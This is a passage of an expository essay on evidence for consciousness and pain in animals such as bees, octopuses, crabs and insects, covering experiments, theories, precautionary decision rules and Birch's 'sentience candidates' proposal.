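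Another candidate is adapting quickly when a rule is reversed. Travers, Frith and Shea showed people arrowheads that helped to predict where a target would appear. When the prediction was reversed, people who could see the arrowheads adjusted within 100 trials. When a mask hid the arrowheads, people didn't adjust, although the arrowheads still biased responses in the direction they pointed.

The third is learning to connect stimuli from different senses, such as a smell and a sound, but the evidence for it is less clear. One team reported that people could connect words and images they had perceived unconsciously, though some participants may have consciously heard a sound without recognising the word.

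Bees might have all three abilities and exercise them unconsciously. Birch therefore wants to know whether masking a stimulus disrupts these abilities in an animal as it does in people. A researcher could flash a coloured disc at a bee, wait a second, and then give it sugar. Once the bee had learned the connection, the researcher could repeat the training with a new colour, this time following each flash immediately with a masking pattern. If the mask worked as it does in humans, the bee would fail to connect the new colour with sugar that came a second later, but would still learn the connection when the disc and the sugar overlapped. The researcher would then test whether the same mask prevented rapid reversal and learning across the senses.

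The bee can't say whether it saw the disc, so researchers have to use the same pattern of results to infer both that the mask worked and that the abilities depend on consciousness. This reasoning isn't viciously circular, because the results could easily turn out differently. The mask might disrupt one ability and spare the others, or disrupt all learning equally.

A sceptic could still say that the mask just weakened the signal, and that the bee failed the harder tasks first because they were harder. The researcher could check this by dimming the disc instead of masking it, until simple learning suffered at least as much as it had under the mask. If the bee could still learn across the gap, a weak signal would be a poor explanation of the masking result. Together, these results would be much better evidence of consciousness than clever behaviour is, though they would not show that bees are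 sentient.

### When an animal fails the tests

Suppose a nematode fails all of these tests. Branding describes two views of what follows. On the symmetry view, good evidence that an animal lacks the markers is a reason to conclude that it isn't conscious. On the asymmetry view, markers can show that an animal is conscious, but their absence isn't evidence either way.

The symmetry view suits people who think they have identified the function of consciousness. Todd Feinberg and Jon Mallatt, for example, look for signs that an animal remembers and weighs rewards and punishments. They conclude that roundworms (nematodes) are not conscious, partly because roundworms don't seem to trade off one motive against another or give themselves painkillers.

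Branding illustrates the asymmetry view with someone who studies only corkscrews and concludes that opening a wine bottle requires a screw. A dinner guest then opens one by pumping air under the cork. Consciousness might likewise depend on one mechanism in humans and another in snails. We can test a bottle opener by trying it on a bottle, but to know whether snails are conscious we would need a general theory, and we can't build one without already knowing which animals are conscious.

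Knowing what consciousness does in humans may not settle which other animals are conscious, because it could do something else in them. Similarly, someone who studied keratin only in reptiles would learn that it forms scales and claws, but not that it forms fur and hooves in mammals.

Both views are too strong as claims about probability. Suppose half of 200 species are conscious, and a marker appears in 60 of the 100 conscious species and in 10 of the others. Of the 130 species without the marker, 40 are conscious, so the marker's absence lowers the probability of consciousness from 50 to 31 percent. The second row of the table is for a marker that suits humans but rarely appears in distantly related species, even conscious ones.

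| Conscious species with the marker | Other species with the marker | Probability of consciousness if present | Probability of consciousness if absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 percent | 10 percent | 86 percent | 31 percent |
| 15 percent | 5 percent | 75 percent | 47 percent |

These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. But if finding a marker makes consciousness more likely, a thorough search that fails to find it must make consciousness at least slightly less likely. For an animal as unlike us as a nematode, the change may be very small. If nobody has looked for the marker, we can learn almost nothing from its apparent absence.

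### Assuming that every animal is conscious

The philosopher Kristin Andrews thinks markers cannot tell us which animals are conscious. In *All Animals are Conscious* (2022), she argues that the method almost guarantees a positive answer for any animal researchers choose to study, even a sponge. In a later paper, which she summarises in *New paper in Mind & Language*, she uses the nematode to present three options. We can accept that the worm is conscious, reject the markers it has, or stop using markers to decide which animals are conscious.

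She recommends the last option. She thinks that only a secure theory could tell us which animals are conscious, and that researchers will get one sooner if they assume all animals are conscious and study how their experiences differ. Tim Bayne and colleagues, whom Branding quotes, make a similar point by comparing the study of consciousness only in humans to the study of the elements only in copper. The assumption is provisional, since Andrews allows in *New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness* that further study might show that some species are not conscious.

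One objection is that "animal" may be the wrong category. *Everything and nothing is conscious* (2026) points out that sponges are animals but have no neurons and hardly move, while some plants and fungi respond to their surroundings in surprisingly complex ways. One could instead assume that everything alive is conscious, or that everything with a nervous system is. The nervous-system version seems better motivated than Andrews's, since most theories link consciousness to what nervous systems do.

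Others reject any default. Mike Dacey argues that no hypothesis should be favoured at the outset, and Elliott Sober that wrongly attributing consciousness and wrongly denying it are both errors, so a default just favours one error over the other. *Everything and nothing is conscious* replies that an assumption can be useful for research without being the one that the evidence best supports. That seems right, but it limits what Andrews's proposal can achieve. A biologist who assumes that sponges are conscious in order to design an experiment has no more reason to believe it than before, and the public may not distinguish such an assumption from a conclusion supported by evidence.

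It is also unclear what could overturn the assumption. Andrews rejects negative markers, such as having too few neurons, because they presuppose knowledge of what consciousness requires. A secure theory could supply that knowledge, but researchers would be developing it while assuming that sponges are conscious. If sponges aren't conscious, traits they share with all other animals could look relevant to consciousness when they aren't. Researchers could reduce this risk by starting with mammals and birds and adding other animals as the evidence improved.

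### Theories in competition

If answering the question requires a secure theory, researchers need ways to eliminate the wrong ones. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest attempt so far, known as Cogitate. Defenders of the two theories agreed in advance on what each predicted and what would count as failure, and neutral teams ran the experiments.

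The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds each. Researchers recorded their brain activity with scanners, magnetic sensors or, in epilepsy patients, electrodes inside the skull.

| Question | Workspace prediction | Integrated information prediction | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is information about the image? | The prefrontal cortex has it | The back of the cortex has it, and prefrontal activity adds nothing | Both areas showed whether it was a face or an object, but only the back reliably showed which way a face was turned |
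| What happens while the image stays on? | Prefrontal activity surges when it appears and again when it disappears | Activity at the back continues throughout | The prefrontal surge came only at the start; some activity at the back continued, but information about which way a face was turned faded |
| Which areas act together? | Prefrontal and visual areas, briefly | Visual areas at the back, throughout | The planned measure supported neither; another measure found brief links between prefrontal and visual areas |

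The missing surge is a serious problem for workspace theory. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted pattern in the main analysis, although some electrodes in visual areas did, so the method could detect it. The missing synchrony is a less decisive problem for integrated information theory, because only 12 electrodes were in the earliest visual areas. Ferrante and colleagues declined to name a winning theory. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* argues that the more important lesson is about the measurements rather than the theories.

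Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, plan a similar test of the two theories in macaques and mice. They will record from individual neurons while the animals watch or listen, and will interfere with the prefrontal cortex, using electrical stimulation in the macaques and, in the mice, light that silences neurons. Workspace theory predicts that this interference will change the information about the stimulus further back in the brain, while integrated information theory predicts that the information will remain.

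The workspace prediction about timing has also changed. In the human study, the theory predicted a surge when the image disappeared, with information stored silently until then. The new protocol instead describes active maintenance and predicts a surge at the end only if the animal is aware that the stimulus has gone. It is reasonable to revise a failed prediction, but this revision doesn't explain the original result, because the people in the human study could plainly see the image disappear.

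Neither contest examines whether an animal is conscious. Gibbons and colleagues assume that macaques and mice consciously perceive the stimuli, citing earlier evidence. If information about a picture remains in a mouse's visual cortex after they silence its prefrontal cortex, that won't show the mouse still sees the picture, because a brain can carry information without any experience of it.

We will learn even less about bees from the results, since bees have neither a prefrontal cortex nor a visual one. As Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge, the contests test each theory's claim about where in the brain consciousness occurs, and theorists can change that claim while keeping the central idea. A workspace theorist who no longer placed the workspace in the prefrontal cortex could still believe that a bee has one in some other structure.

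The contests could still help indirectly. If ignition occurs in people, monkeys and mice, researchers might be able to use recordings from single neurons to describe it precisely enough to look for something similar in insects. If a theory kept failing tests in all three species, it would deserve less weight when we consider bees.

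## What do experiments show about octopuses, crabs and insects?

Researchers can look for markers of felt pain in an octopus or a bee, and judge how strong the evidence is overall, without settling which theory of consciousness is true. In 2021 a team at the London School of Economics did this for the British government, which was considering whether to extend animal welfare law to cephalopods (octopuses, squid, cuttlefish and nautiluses) and decapods (crabs, lobsters, crayfish and shrimps). The government later included both groups in its Animal Welfare (Sentience) Bill.

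### Eight criteria and a count

For *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans* (2021), Birch, Burn and colleagues drew on more than 300 studies. They chose eight criteria, four about the nervous system and four about behaviour, and rated their confidence that each group of animals meets each one. "Very high" confidence leaves no room for reasonable doubt, while "high" leaves a little. "Medium" means they had concerns about the evidence's reliability, and "low" means they found little evidence either way. They reserved "very low" and "no confidence" for seriously inadequate or missing evidence, so a low rating doesn't mean that the animal lacks the feature.

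The table gives the ratings for octopuses, true crabs and two groups of shrimps. The penaeid shrimps include commercially farmed species.

| Criterion | Octopuses | True crabs | Caridean shrimps | Penaeid shrimps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nociceptors | Very high | High | High | High |
| Brain regions that combine information from different senses | Very high | Very high | Very high | Low |
| Nerve pathways from the nociceptors to those regions | High | Low | Low | Low |
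| Painkillers, anaesthetics or the body's own chemicals change the response to harm | High | Very high | Medium | Medium |
| Weighing harm against reward | Medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Flexible self-protection, such as tending a wound | Very high | Very high | Medium | Low |
| Learning by association about harm | Very high | High | Low | Low |
| Seeking pain relief when injured | High | Very low | Very low | Very low |
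| Criteria rated high or very high | 7 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Evidence of sentience | Very strong | Strong | Some | Unknown |

The overall grade depends on how many criteria an animal meets with high or very high confidence. Seven or eight count as very strong evidence of sentience, five or six as strong, three or four as substantial, and two as some evidence. If an animal meets one or none, the reviewers call sentience "unknown or unlikely", choosing "unlikely" only if good studies have shown that the other features are absent.

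The scores differ mainly because researchers have studied some animals much more than others. Octopuses and true crabs have had sustained attention, while hardly anyone has studied penaeid shrimps. The reviewers never had high confidence that a group failed a criterion. But they had chosen animals that already seemed plausible candidates, and they note that a review of jellyfish might have turned out differently. Laboratory rats would meet all eight criteria, and on current evidence jellyfish and sea anemones would not convincingly meet any.

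Counting criteria is a crude method, as the reviewers acknowledge. Both of the caridean shrimps' high ratings are for anatomy, and an animal that feels nothing could easily have nociceptors. Seeking pain relief is much stronger evidence, but it also counts as only one criterion. Nicola Clayton, who wrote the foreword, also wonders whether the two criteria involving painkillers tend to be met together, in which case an animal could score twice for much the same evidence. *Defending and refining the Birch et al. (2021) precautionary framework* (Fischer, Gottlieb and Schnell, 2025) defends the use of a threshold but suggests revisions that would produce fewer false positives.

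The reviewers recommended that the law treat all cephalopods and decapods as sentient, including species that nobody has tested. They point out that legislators already do this for vertebrates, although much of the evidence about mammals comes from rats. This is a fair argument for including a little-studied shrimp, but it is less convincing for some other species. Evidence from octopuses, for example, is a weaker guide to nautiluses than to other octopuses, because nautiluses lack the vertical lobe, the main centre for learning and memory in an octopus's brain.

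### Acid and anaesthetic in octopuses and cuttlefish

The octopuses' high rating for seeking pain relief relied on one experiment, which the biologist Robyn Crook published in 2021. She let Bock's pygmy octopuses choose between two chambers, one marked with dots and the other with stripes, and noted which each animal preferred. She then injected acetic acid, an irritant, into an arm of some of the octopuses and confined them in their preferred chamber. Some later received lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, and spent 20 minutes in the other chamber. *Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs*, by Schnell, Browning and colleagues, describes four groups of seven or eight animals each.

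| Injections | Later choice of chamber |
|---|---|
| Saline only | No change |
| Acid only | Avoided the chamber they had preferred |
| Acid, then lidocaine | Preferred the chamber where they had felt the effects of lidocaine |
| Saline, then lidocaine | No change |
| Acid, then saline | Not tested |

The last row matters because the experiment had only two chambers, so an octopus that avoided one would spend more time in the other even if it didn't value the lidocaine. If octopuses given acid and then saline had shown a weaker preference for the second chamber, pain relief would have explained the difference well. Schnell and colleagues, who also wrote the 2021 review, have since lowered the rating for pain-relief seeking from high to medium.

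Octopuses avoided the chamber where they had felt the acid, which is much better evidence of pain than withdrawal alone. Even a severed octopus arm pulls away from a pinch, but it can't choose between a chamber marked with dots and one marked with stripes. To make that choice, the octopus had to connect what had happened to its arm with the place where it happened, and act on that connection afterwards. A sceptic can still reply that people sometimes learn simple associations unconsciously.

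Lidocaine also stopped the octopuses from grooming the injected spot with their beaks, and it silenced the activity Crook had recorded in the nerves between the arms and the brain. The grooming therefore depended on signals from the injury, but this doesn't show what the brain did with those signals, because a local anaesthetic can block them before they reach it. While grooming, the octopuses stripped away some of their own skin, which they don't do after a crush, a pinch or a cut. Schnell and colleagues suggest that this might release the venom from a sting. If so, an octopus may register the kind of injury it has as well as its location.

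*Designing Brains for Pain* presents an argument for doubting that octopuses feel pain, based on experiments in which researchers removed parts of the octopus brain. Octopuses without one set of lobes still swim away from harm and can still learn from electric shocks to avoid things they see, although that learning depends on other lobes. According to the argument, pain could cause all this behaviour only if it arose separately in several parts of the brain, which is unlikely. But swimming away may be a reflex that doesn't need pain, and several learning systems could receive signals from a single source of pain elsewhere. Knowing which lobes an octopus needs for each task therefore doesn't establish where in the brain any pain arises.

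Kuo, Sneddon and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Lidocaine on Pain-Related Grooming in Cuttlefish*, tested how young pharaoh cuttlefish respond to an injection of acid in one arm. They filmed the animals for ten minutes and measured how long each one touched the spot with its other arms. Six of the seven groups had six animals, and the other had five. Cuttlefish that were handled and anaesthetised but not injected never groomed, and those injected with seawater groomed very little. A stronger dose of acid produced more grooming than a weaker one. At each dose, every cuttlefish that received acid alone groomed for longer than any that also received lidocaine, a local anaesthetic.

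That is a very clear result for such small groups, though the paper gives a total of 35 cuttlefish but its groups add up to 41. Rats groom an injected paw even after surgeons have disconnected the forebrain, so grooming a wound does not demonstrate that an animal is aware of the damage, contrary to what Kuo and colleagues conclude. The experiment does show that a cuttlefish locates an injury and responds in proportion to its severity, which is some evidence of pain.

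After an injury to an arm or a fin, squid become more sensitive to touch all over the body and flee from threats sooner, but unlike octopuses, they haven't been seen tending the wound. They can reach it, since injured squid have handled areas close by. An animal whose nerves don't signal where an injury is might still feel bad all over, so wound-tending may be a better criterion for octopuses than for squid.

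The published update, *Sentience in cephalopod molluscs* (2026), finds that octopuses and cuttlefish each meet six criteria, squid five and nautiluses one. In 2021, octopuses met seven, and cuttlefish and squid four each. Cuttlefish gained two criteria, wound-tending and a response to painkillers, largely because of Kuo's experiment. Clayton's worry about related criteria would lead us to expect such a joint gain. This single experiment moved cuttlefish from "substantial" to "strong", although it tested only young animals of one species.

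### Crabs that give up a shell

Hermit crabs live in empty snail shells, which protect them from predators, and they prefer some shells to others. Robert Elwood and his colleagues gave hermit crabs small electric shocks inside their shells. Some crabs left, and they left poor shells more readily than good ones. In a later experiment, crabs that could smell a predator were less likely to leave. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, crabs that stayed in their shells after a shock were more willing to change shells later.

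If leaving were a fixed reflex, the quality of the shell shouldn't matter, but other stimuli can suppress some reflexes. Sea anemones, which have no brain, suppress some of theirs when another anemone is nearby, and the smell of a predator might affect a shocked crab in the same way. It is harder to explain why the crabs that stayed were later more willing to move, because by then the shock was over. They may have remembered it as bad, or it may have left them generally more restless.

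Birch and colleagues had only medium confidence that hermit crabs and their close relatives weigh harm against reward, and low confidence for true crabs. They wanted evidence that the animal compares the two on a common scale. Experimenters could test this by varying the strength of the shock and the quality of the shell in several steps. If each improvement in the shell led a crab to tolerate a slightly stronger shock, the result would be hard to explain as one stimulus blocking the response to another.

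True crabs get their strong grade from other evidence, including how they treat injuries. In *Effects of Acetic Acid and Morphine in Shore Crabs, Carcinus maenas* (2024), Barr and Elwood injected acetic acid into one leg of each crab. The crabs rubbed the leg and held it off the floor of the tank, and some cast it off. Morphine did not reduce these responses, though it changed the crabs' behavior in other ways.

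One explanation is that crabs feel pain but control it with chemicals other than opioids. The 2021 review had already dropped an older criterion that required opioid receptors, because other chemicals could do the same job. That was sensible, but morphine's effect on trout is part of the case for pain in fish, so morphine's failure in crabs should count slightly against pain, or at least against pain like a trout's. The rubbing and leg-lifting still need explaining, and Barr and Elwood think these behaviours support the case for pain.

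There is less evidence of sentience in other decapods. *Sentience in decapod crustaceans*, a journal article presenting the same framework, reports that true crabs meet five criteria and that lobsters and hermit crabs each meet three.

### Bees, heat and small wooden balls

People used to argue that insects feel no pain because they keep feeding and mating after severe injuries. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that the evidence for this behavior appears to be anecdotal rather than systematic. Even if some insects do carry on after some injuries, many respond strongly to heat.

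In 2022 Matilda Gibbons and her colleagues let bumblebees choose between heated and unheated feeders, which were different colours and held sugar water of varying strength. The bees avoided the heated feeders when the unheated ones were just as sweet, but used the heated ones more as the researchers made the unheated ones less sweet. This meets the demand for graded evidence better than the hermit crab experiments do, because the bees' choices shifted as the reward changed. The bees relied on the colours they had learned to associate with each feeder and chose before they felt the heat, so the decision depended on the brain and not only on the nerves in their feet.

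In another experiment, researchers touched a bee's antenna with a hot probe, and the bee groomed that antenna for several minutes. DeGrazia was agnostic about pain in bees partly because this kind of evidence had been missing.

Other experiments test for something more like pleasure. Bumblebees can learn to roll a ball to a target for sugar. In 2022 researchers in Lars Chittka's laboratory in London reported that bumblebees also roll balls for no reward. They watched 45 bees that could walk straight to their food or turn aside to an area with small wooden balls. Every bee rolled a ball at least once, and one did so 117 times. Young bees rolled balls more than older ones, as might be expected if they were playing. The researchers then let other bees spend time in two chambers of different colours, only one of which contained balls. After the balls were removed, the bees preferred the colour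 of the chamber that had contained balls.

The colour test suggests that bees found something about the balls rewarding, since they had gained no food. It doesn't show that rolling a ball feels good, because a brain can reinforce an action without any feeling of pleasure. Handling small objects is also useful practice for getting into flowers, which would explain why the behaviour evolved but not what the bee feels, if anything.

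*Honeybee Sentience* (Bava, Formato and colleagues, 2025) emphasises judgement-bias experiments, in which bumblebees treated an ambiguous stimulus more optimistically after an unexpected reward. The effect depends on dopamine, which is also involved in reward in vertebrates. In 2025 researchers in China reported that this optimism can spread between bumblebees. Bees that had been with a recently rewarded bee approached ambiguous flowers more readily, without receiving a reward themselves. These results make it less likely that sugar simply gave the bees more energy. But an unfelt state of arousal could also make a bee bolder and spread to its neighbours.

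Most of this evidence comes from adult bees. In 2022, Gibbons and colleagues applied the eight criteria to six insect orders and found large differences between them.

| Insects | Criteria met | Evidence of pain |
|---|---|---|
| Adult flies and mosquitoes | 6 | Strong |
| Adult cockroaches and termites | 6 | Strong |
| Adult bees, wasps and ants | 3 to 4 | Substantial |
| Adult moths and butterflies | 3 to 4 | Substantial |
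| Adult crickets and grasshoppers | 3 to 4 | Substantial |
| Adult beetles | Fewer than 3 | Weaker |

Flies and cockroaches are common laboratory animals, and researchers know far more about how their nerves process harmful stimuli than about how bees' nerves do. The bee experiments with heat came out around the same time as the review or later. The difference in evidence therefore does not show that a cockroach is more likely to feel pain than a bee.

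Young insects generally scored lower than adults, although some, including young flies and cockroaches, still reached "substantial". Researchers have tested larvae less, and some young insects also have very different nervous systems from adults. A young cockroach resembles a small adult, but a fly rebuilds much of its nervous system during metamorphosis, and a fruit fly larva has only a small fraction of the adult's neurons. Experiments on adult flies therefore can't settle what maggots feel. This matters because black soldier fly farmers slaughter most of their flies as larvae.

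### A midbrain in an insect

Behavioural evidence does not show which parts of a bee's brain could produce experience. In 2016, Andrew Barron and Colin Klein argued that a set of structures in the insect brain performs the function that Merker attributes to the vertebrate midbrain, and that insects are therefore conscious too.

Their main candidate is the central complex, which helps an insect hold a course. The insect's brain predicts what a turn will look like and subtracts the prediction to separate its own turning from movement in the world. The central complex also tracks the insect's heading, even when the insect briefly loses sight of its landmark. It works with the mushroom bodies, where insects learn what is good or bad for them. These values change with the insect's condition. For example, the smell of food attracts a fly only when the fly is hungry.

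Klein and Barron (2025), in *Phenomenal interface theory*, have since tried to describe more precisely what this system does. They start from the problem of choosing what to do next, as when a foraging bee has to choose between nectar and pollen, save energy, avoid predators and decide when to go home. According to the theory, the bee's brain converts what the bee senses, needs and has learned into a common form, then estimates how each available action would serve each of the bee's aims. Klein and Barron call the part that does this a "phenomenal interface".

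Each action gets a list of values rather than a single score. This might matter if, for example, a bee had time for one more trip before a storm and its colony was short of both nectar and pollen.

| Trip | Nectar | Pollen |
|---|---|---|
| Clover | 10 | 0 |
| Poppies | 0 | 10 |
| Mixed meadow | 4 | 4 |

If the bee gives nectar and pollen fixed weights that add up to 1, the meadow always scores 4. At least one of clover and poppies always scores 5 or more, so the bee will never choose the meadow, even if a little of each food would be best for the colony. To choose the meadow, it needs to keep the two values separate and compare them according to its situation. Klein and Barron therefore reject the idea that an animal must reduce everything to one fixed scale. Their view differs slightly from that of the 2021 review, which looked for an "evaluative common currency". The heated-feeder results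 don't settle which account is right, because a bee could trade heat against sugar under either one.

On this theory, the interface gives the insect a point of view. The insect represents the world "from here", without any concept of itself, and finds things in that world attractive or unpleasant. If the theory is right, bees are sentient as well as conscious, because the process that makes them conscious also makes things feel good or bad to them. An earlier version that relied only on a model of the bee moving through space would have left open whether bees have such feelings.

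Klein and Barron say they assume that activity in certain kinds of brain structure is sufficient for consciousness. They aim to describe what those structures do, not to prove that this produces experience. Someone who doubts Merker's theory of vertebrates therefore has little reason to accept its extension to insects. In a reply to the 2016 argument, the philosopher Christopher Hill objected that the human midbrain controls behaviour far more primitive than the behaviour that seems to depend on consciousness.

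It is also hard to tell which systems are conscious under the theory. Klein and Barron think that the nematode *C. elegans* has no phenomenal interface, because its drives mostly run in parallel and inhibit one another instead of entering a common framework. They also exclude slime moulds, pea plants and room-cleaning robots, because they think a system has to solve the problem in the right way. But they acknowledge that nobody yet knows exactly what calculation a phenomenal interface performs. Until somebody does, it is hard to be confident that a bee, whose circuitry is very different from ours, performs it and that a sophisticated robot does not. The contrast with the nematode is more convincing because it relies on a known difference in how the worm's drives interact.

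### Could a robot do the same without feeling?

In 2016 the biologist Shelley Adamo argued that insects might behave as if they were in pain without feeling it, because engineers can program robots to behave the same way. A robot could guard a damaged leg, learn to avoid whatever had damaged it and accept some damage in return for a reward, and few people would think it was suffering. The philosopher Sean Allen-Hermanson had suggested in 2008 that honeybees are "natural zombies", whose apparent consciousness is a collection of well-adapted reflexes.

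Bees' trade-offs and their ball-rolling without reward count against the claim that they have only reflexes. They don't refute Adamo's argument, because engineers could program those behaviours too. Birch and colleagues accept that any set of signs could conceivably occur without sentience, but they also say that rats meet all eight of their criteria. An engineer could in principle copy a rat's behaviour as well as a bee's, and could eventually copy a human's wincing and crying out. If the mere possibility of an unfeeling copy made behaviour worthless as evidence, we would have to ignore the behaviour of mammals as well.

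Adamo can reply that the case for mammals doesn't depend on behaviour alone. A rat has the same six-layered neocortex that is closely linked to experience in humans, inherited from an ancestor it shares with us. Neither a robot nor a bee has one. This reply works, so the robot argument doesn't rule out mammals. But it does show that the same behaviour is stronger evidence of experience in a rat than in a bee, because we have independent reasons to think the rat's behaviour has the same cause as ours.

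The bee's behaviour may still be some evidence of feeling. A robot guards its leg because somebody who had seen injured animals programmed it to, but nobody designed the bee to imitate a creature in pain. Its behaviour evolved because it was useful, so its weight as evidence depends on whether evolution was more likely to produce it with feeling or without it. Sinmez and colleagues take a similar view in their comparison of animals and machines. They argue that a function a machine can perform isn't sufficient evidence of feeling, but might still contribute to feeling in a suitable animal.

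Adamo also argues from evolution. Neurons take a lot of energy to build and run, and insects have few of them. If a program without feeling would protect an insect just as well and use less energy, natural selection should have favoured it. This is persuasive if feeling requires extra circuits on top of those that control behaviour, as a demanding higher-order theory implies. Klein and Barron would deny that anything extra is needed, since on their theory experience comes from the same processing that chooses the action. Counting a bee's neurons can't settle this disagreement, because it is about what the neurons would have to do.

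Experiments could make some progress by comparing conscious and unconscious processing within the same species, as Birch's proposal for masking a stimulus from a bee would do. *Animal sentience* (Browning and Birch 2022) calls for better ways to make this comparison for feelings such as pain, which matters most to an affective sentientist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, researchers have separated conscious from unconscious vision in macaques but never in rodents. Someone who refuses to believe that a bee feels pain until it passes such a test would, to be consistent, have to explain why a rat doesn't need to pass one too. The rat's cortex is a good reason, but it comes from anatomy rather than from such a test, and it holds only if the bee's different anatomy can't perform the same function.

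## How should we treat animals that may or may not be conscious?

The experiments on crabs and insects don't prove that these animals feel pain, but farmers and legislators have to decide how to treat them anyway. They could follow one of three rules:

- High confidence: people may treat an animal as if it felt nothing until they have proof, or something close to it, that it is sentient.
- Expected value: people should multiply the harm an animal would suffer if it were sentient by the probability that it is sentient, then compare the result with the cost of preventing the harm.
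- Proportionate precaution: once there is a realistic possibility that an animal is sentient, people should take precautions in proportion to the risk.

In *The Moral Problem of Other Minds*, Sebo (2018) compares three similar rules and concludes that the least plausible is the one that lets people treat uncertain cases as non-sentient. His precautionary principle is stricter than the rule above because it requires people to treat a possibly sentient animal as sentient.

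### One cricket farm

Imagine a farm that kills 10 million adult crickets a year by a method that takes ten minutes. A machine that kills them almost instantly would cost the farm an extra $2,000 a year. Suppose that crickets have a 20 percent probability of being sentient and that, if they are, a dying cricket suffers one hundredth as intensely as a person would. All these figures are invented.

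If crickets are sentient, the slow method causes 100 million minutes of cricket suffering a year. If that suffering is one hundredth as intense as human suffering, it equals about 16,700 hours of human suffering. Multiplying by the 20 percent probability that crickets are sentient leaves about 3,300 hours. If preventing an hour of human suffering is worth $10, the machine is worth about $33,000 a year, far more than it costs. Under the expected-value rule, the machine would be worth buying at any probability of sentience above 1.2 percent.

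The table varies the probability and the price. It sets the bar for high confidence at 90 percent.

| Probability of sentience | Yearly cost | High confidence | Expected value | Proportionate precaution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | $2,000 | No duty to buy | Buy (worth $33,000) | Probably buy |
| 20 percent | $50,000 | No duty to buy | Don't buy (worth $33,000) | Open to debate |
| 2 percent, for an animal that hardly anyone has studied | $2,000 | No duty to buy | Buy (worth $3,300) | Do more research first |
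| 95 percent | $50,000 | Buy | Buy (worth $158,000) | Probably buy |

Under the high-confidence rule, the farmer may ignore the crickets' suffering if the chance that they are conscious is 89 percent, but must count it in full at 91 percent. People don't usually reason this way about risk. A surgeon who thought there was a 20 percent chance that a patient could feel the knife would give more anaesthetic.

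*The Edge of Sentience* (Birch, 2024) opens with a real case of this kind. Kate Bainbridge was 26 when brain inflammation left her unresponsive for about five months. Her doctors presumed she was unconscious, and nobody explained her feeding tube to her. When she could communicate again, she described how frightening and painful her treatment had been. Her case is a good reason to reject the high-confidence rule for human patients, but a weaker reason to reject it for crickets, because we already know that humans can suffer.

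The other two rules disagree in the second and third rows. Expected value gives a definite answer in both, but only because someone supplied a probability, an intensity and a price. The precautionary rule needs none of these figures, so its answers are vaguer. A government could reasonably use more than one rule. In *The Role of Neuroscience in Precise, Precautionary, and Probabilistic Accounts of Sentience*, for example, Shriver recommends a precautionary approach for basic protections but thinks other approaches have uses too.

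### Two declarations

The precautionary rule applies only when sentience is a realistic possibility, so someone has to judge whether it is. Groups of researchers have twice issued public statements about what the evidence supports, in Cambridge in 2012 and in New York in 2024.

| Animals | Cambridge, 2012 | New York, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Mammals and birds | They have the neurological substrates that generate consciousness | There is "strong scientific support" for attributing conscious experience to them |
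| Octopuses | The same as for mammals and birds | There is "at least a realistic possibility" of conscious experience |
| Fish, reptiles and amphibians | The conclusion does not name them | The same as for octopuses |
| Crabs and insects | The conclusion does not name them | The same as for octopuses |

The New York signatories cover more animals but make a more cautious claim about each. The Cambridge wording assumes that scientists know which brain structures generate consciousness, but they still disagree about that. The New York signatories add a moral claim, that it is irresponsible to ignore a realistic possibility that an animal is conscious when making decisions that affect it.

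Andrews, who drafted the New York Declaration with Birch and Sebo after meetings with 39 scholars, says they did not conclude that insects are obviously conscious. According to Scientific American's *Do Insects Have an Inner Life?*, about 40 people had signed the declaration on the first morning. By November 2024 it had 480 signatures.

In *Premature declarations on animal consciousness hinder progress*, the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau (2024) argues that the signatories overstated the science. He objects that their evidence mostly concerns flexible behaviour, such as learning and problem-solving, whereas their claim is about phenomenal consciousness. He argues that such behaviour can occur without consciousness, because people with blindsight can avoid obstacles they report not seeing, and decapitated insects show some signs of learning. He also doubts the signatories' "wide agreement", since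 well-known researchers such as LeDoux are sceptical even about rodent consciousness. He complains that the media have already told the public that experts have declared insects conscious, which he thinks could encourage misinformed activism. He also thinks more and more serious people will probably stop taking the field seriously.

Lau's criticism is strongest against the claim about birds. The crow experiments did not separate having an experience from making a perceptual decision, so they don't justify claiming "strong scientific support". The criticism is weaker against the claim about insects, because a possibility can be realistic even if nobody can yet measure it. Lau would like to believe that birds and nonhuman mammals are probably conscious, and he calls some of the findings suggestive.

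The signatories' argument has another gap, which Lau does not mention. It moves from conscious experience to welfare risks, but an affective sentientist would want a realistic possibility of valenced experience, meaning experience that feels good or bad. Birch frames the question this way in his book.

### Sentience candidates

Birch proposes that policymakers ask whether an animal is a "sentience candidate" rather than whether it is sentient. An animal is a candidate if the evidence implies a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and is rich enough for people to identify welfare risks and design precautions. An animal that falls short is an "investigation priority" if human activity affects it and more research could plausibly make it a candidate.

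| Sentience candidates | Investigation priorities |
|---|---|
| All adult vertebrates | Insect larvae |
| Octopuses, squid and cuttlefish | Penaeid shrimps |
| Crabs, lobsters, crayfish and caridean shrimps | Spiders |
| Adult insects | Snails, slugs and nematodes |

The farm's crickets are therefore candidates, but black soldier fly larvae are not. Birch excludes larvae because their central complex, the part of the insect brain that Barron and Klein emphasise, has not fully developed. He calls this a judgement call that other experts might make differently. He also proposes that companies farming either kind of animal should need a licence, so the larvae would still have some protection. To get a licence, a company would have to follow a code of good practice and, where necessary, pay for the research behind it.

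This rests on what he calls the zone of reasonable disagreement, the range of scientific and ethical views that a reasonable person could hold on present evidence. He argues that people with any of these views accept a duty not to cause gratuitous suffering, whether they base it on animal rights, utilitarianism, or a religious duty of stewardship. Suffering is gratuitous if nobody could reasonably defend the activity that causes it, or if the people responsible fail to take proportionate precautions. A cook who boils a crab alive without considering the evidence is negligent on this view, even if he sincerely believes that crabs feel nothing.

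People will still disagree about which precautions are proportionate. Birch wants citizens' panels, ideally of at least 150 randomly selected people, to advise on this. Scientists would tell the panel how much each option reduces the risk, and the panel would apply four tests. For the cricket farm, these might be:

1. Permissibility in principle: does requiring the machine violate anyone's basic rights?
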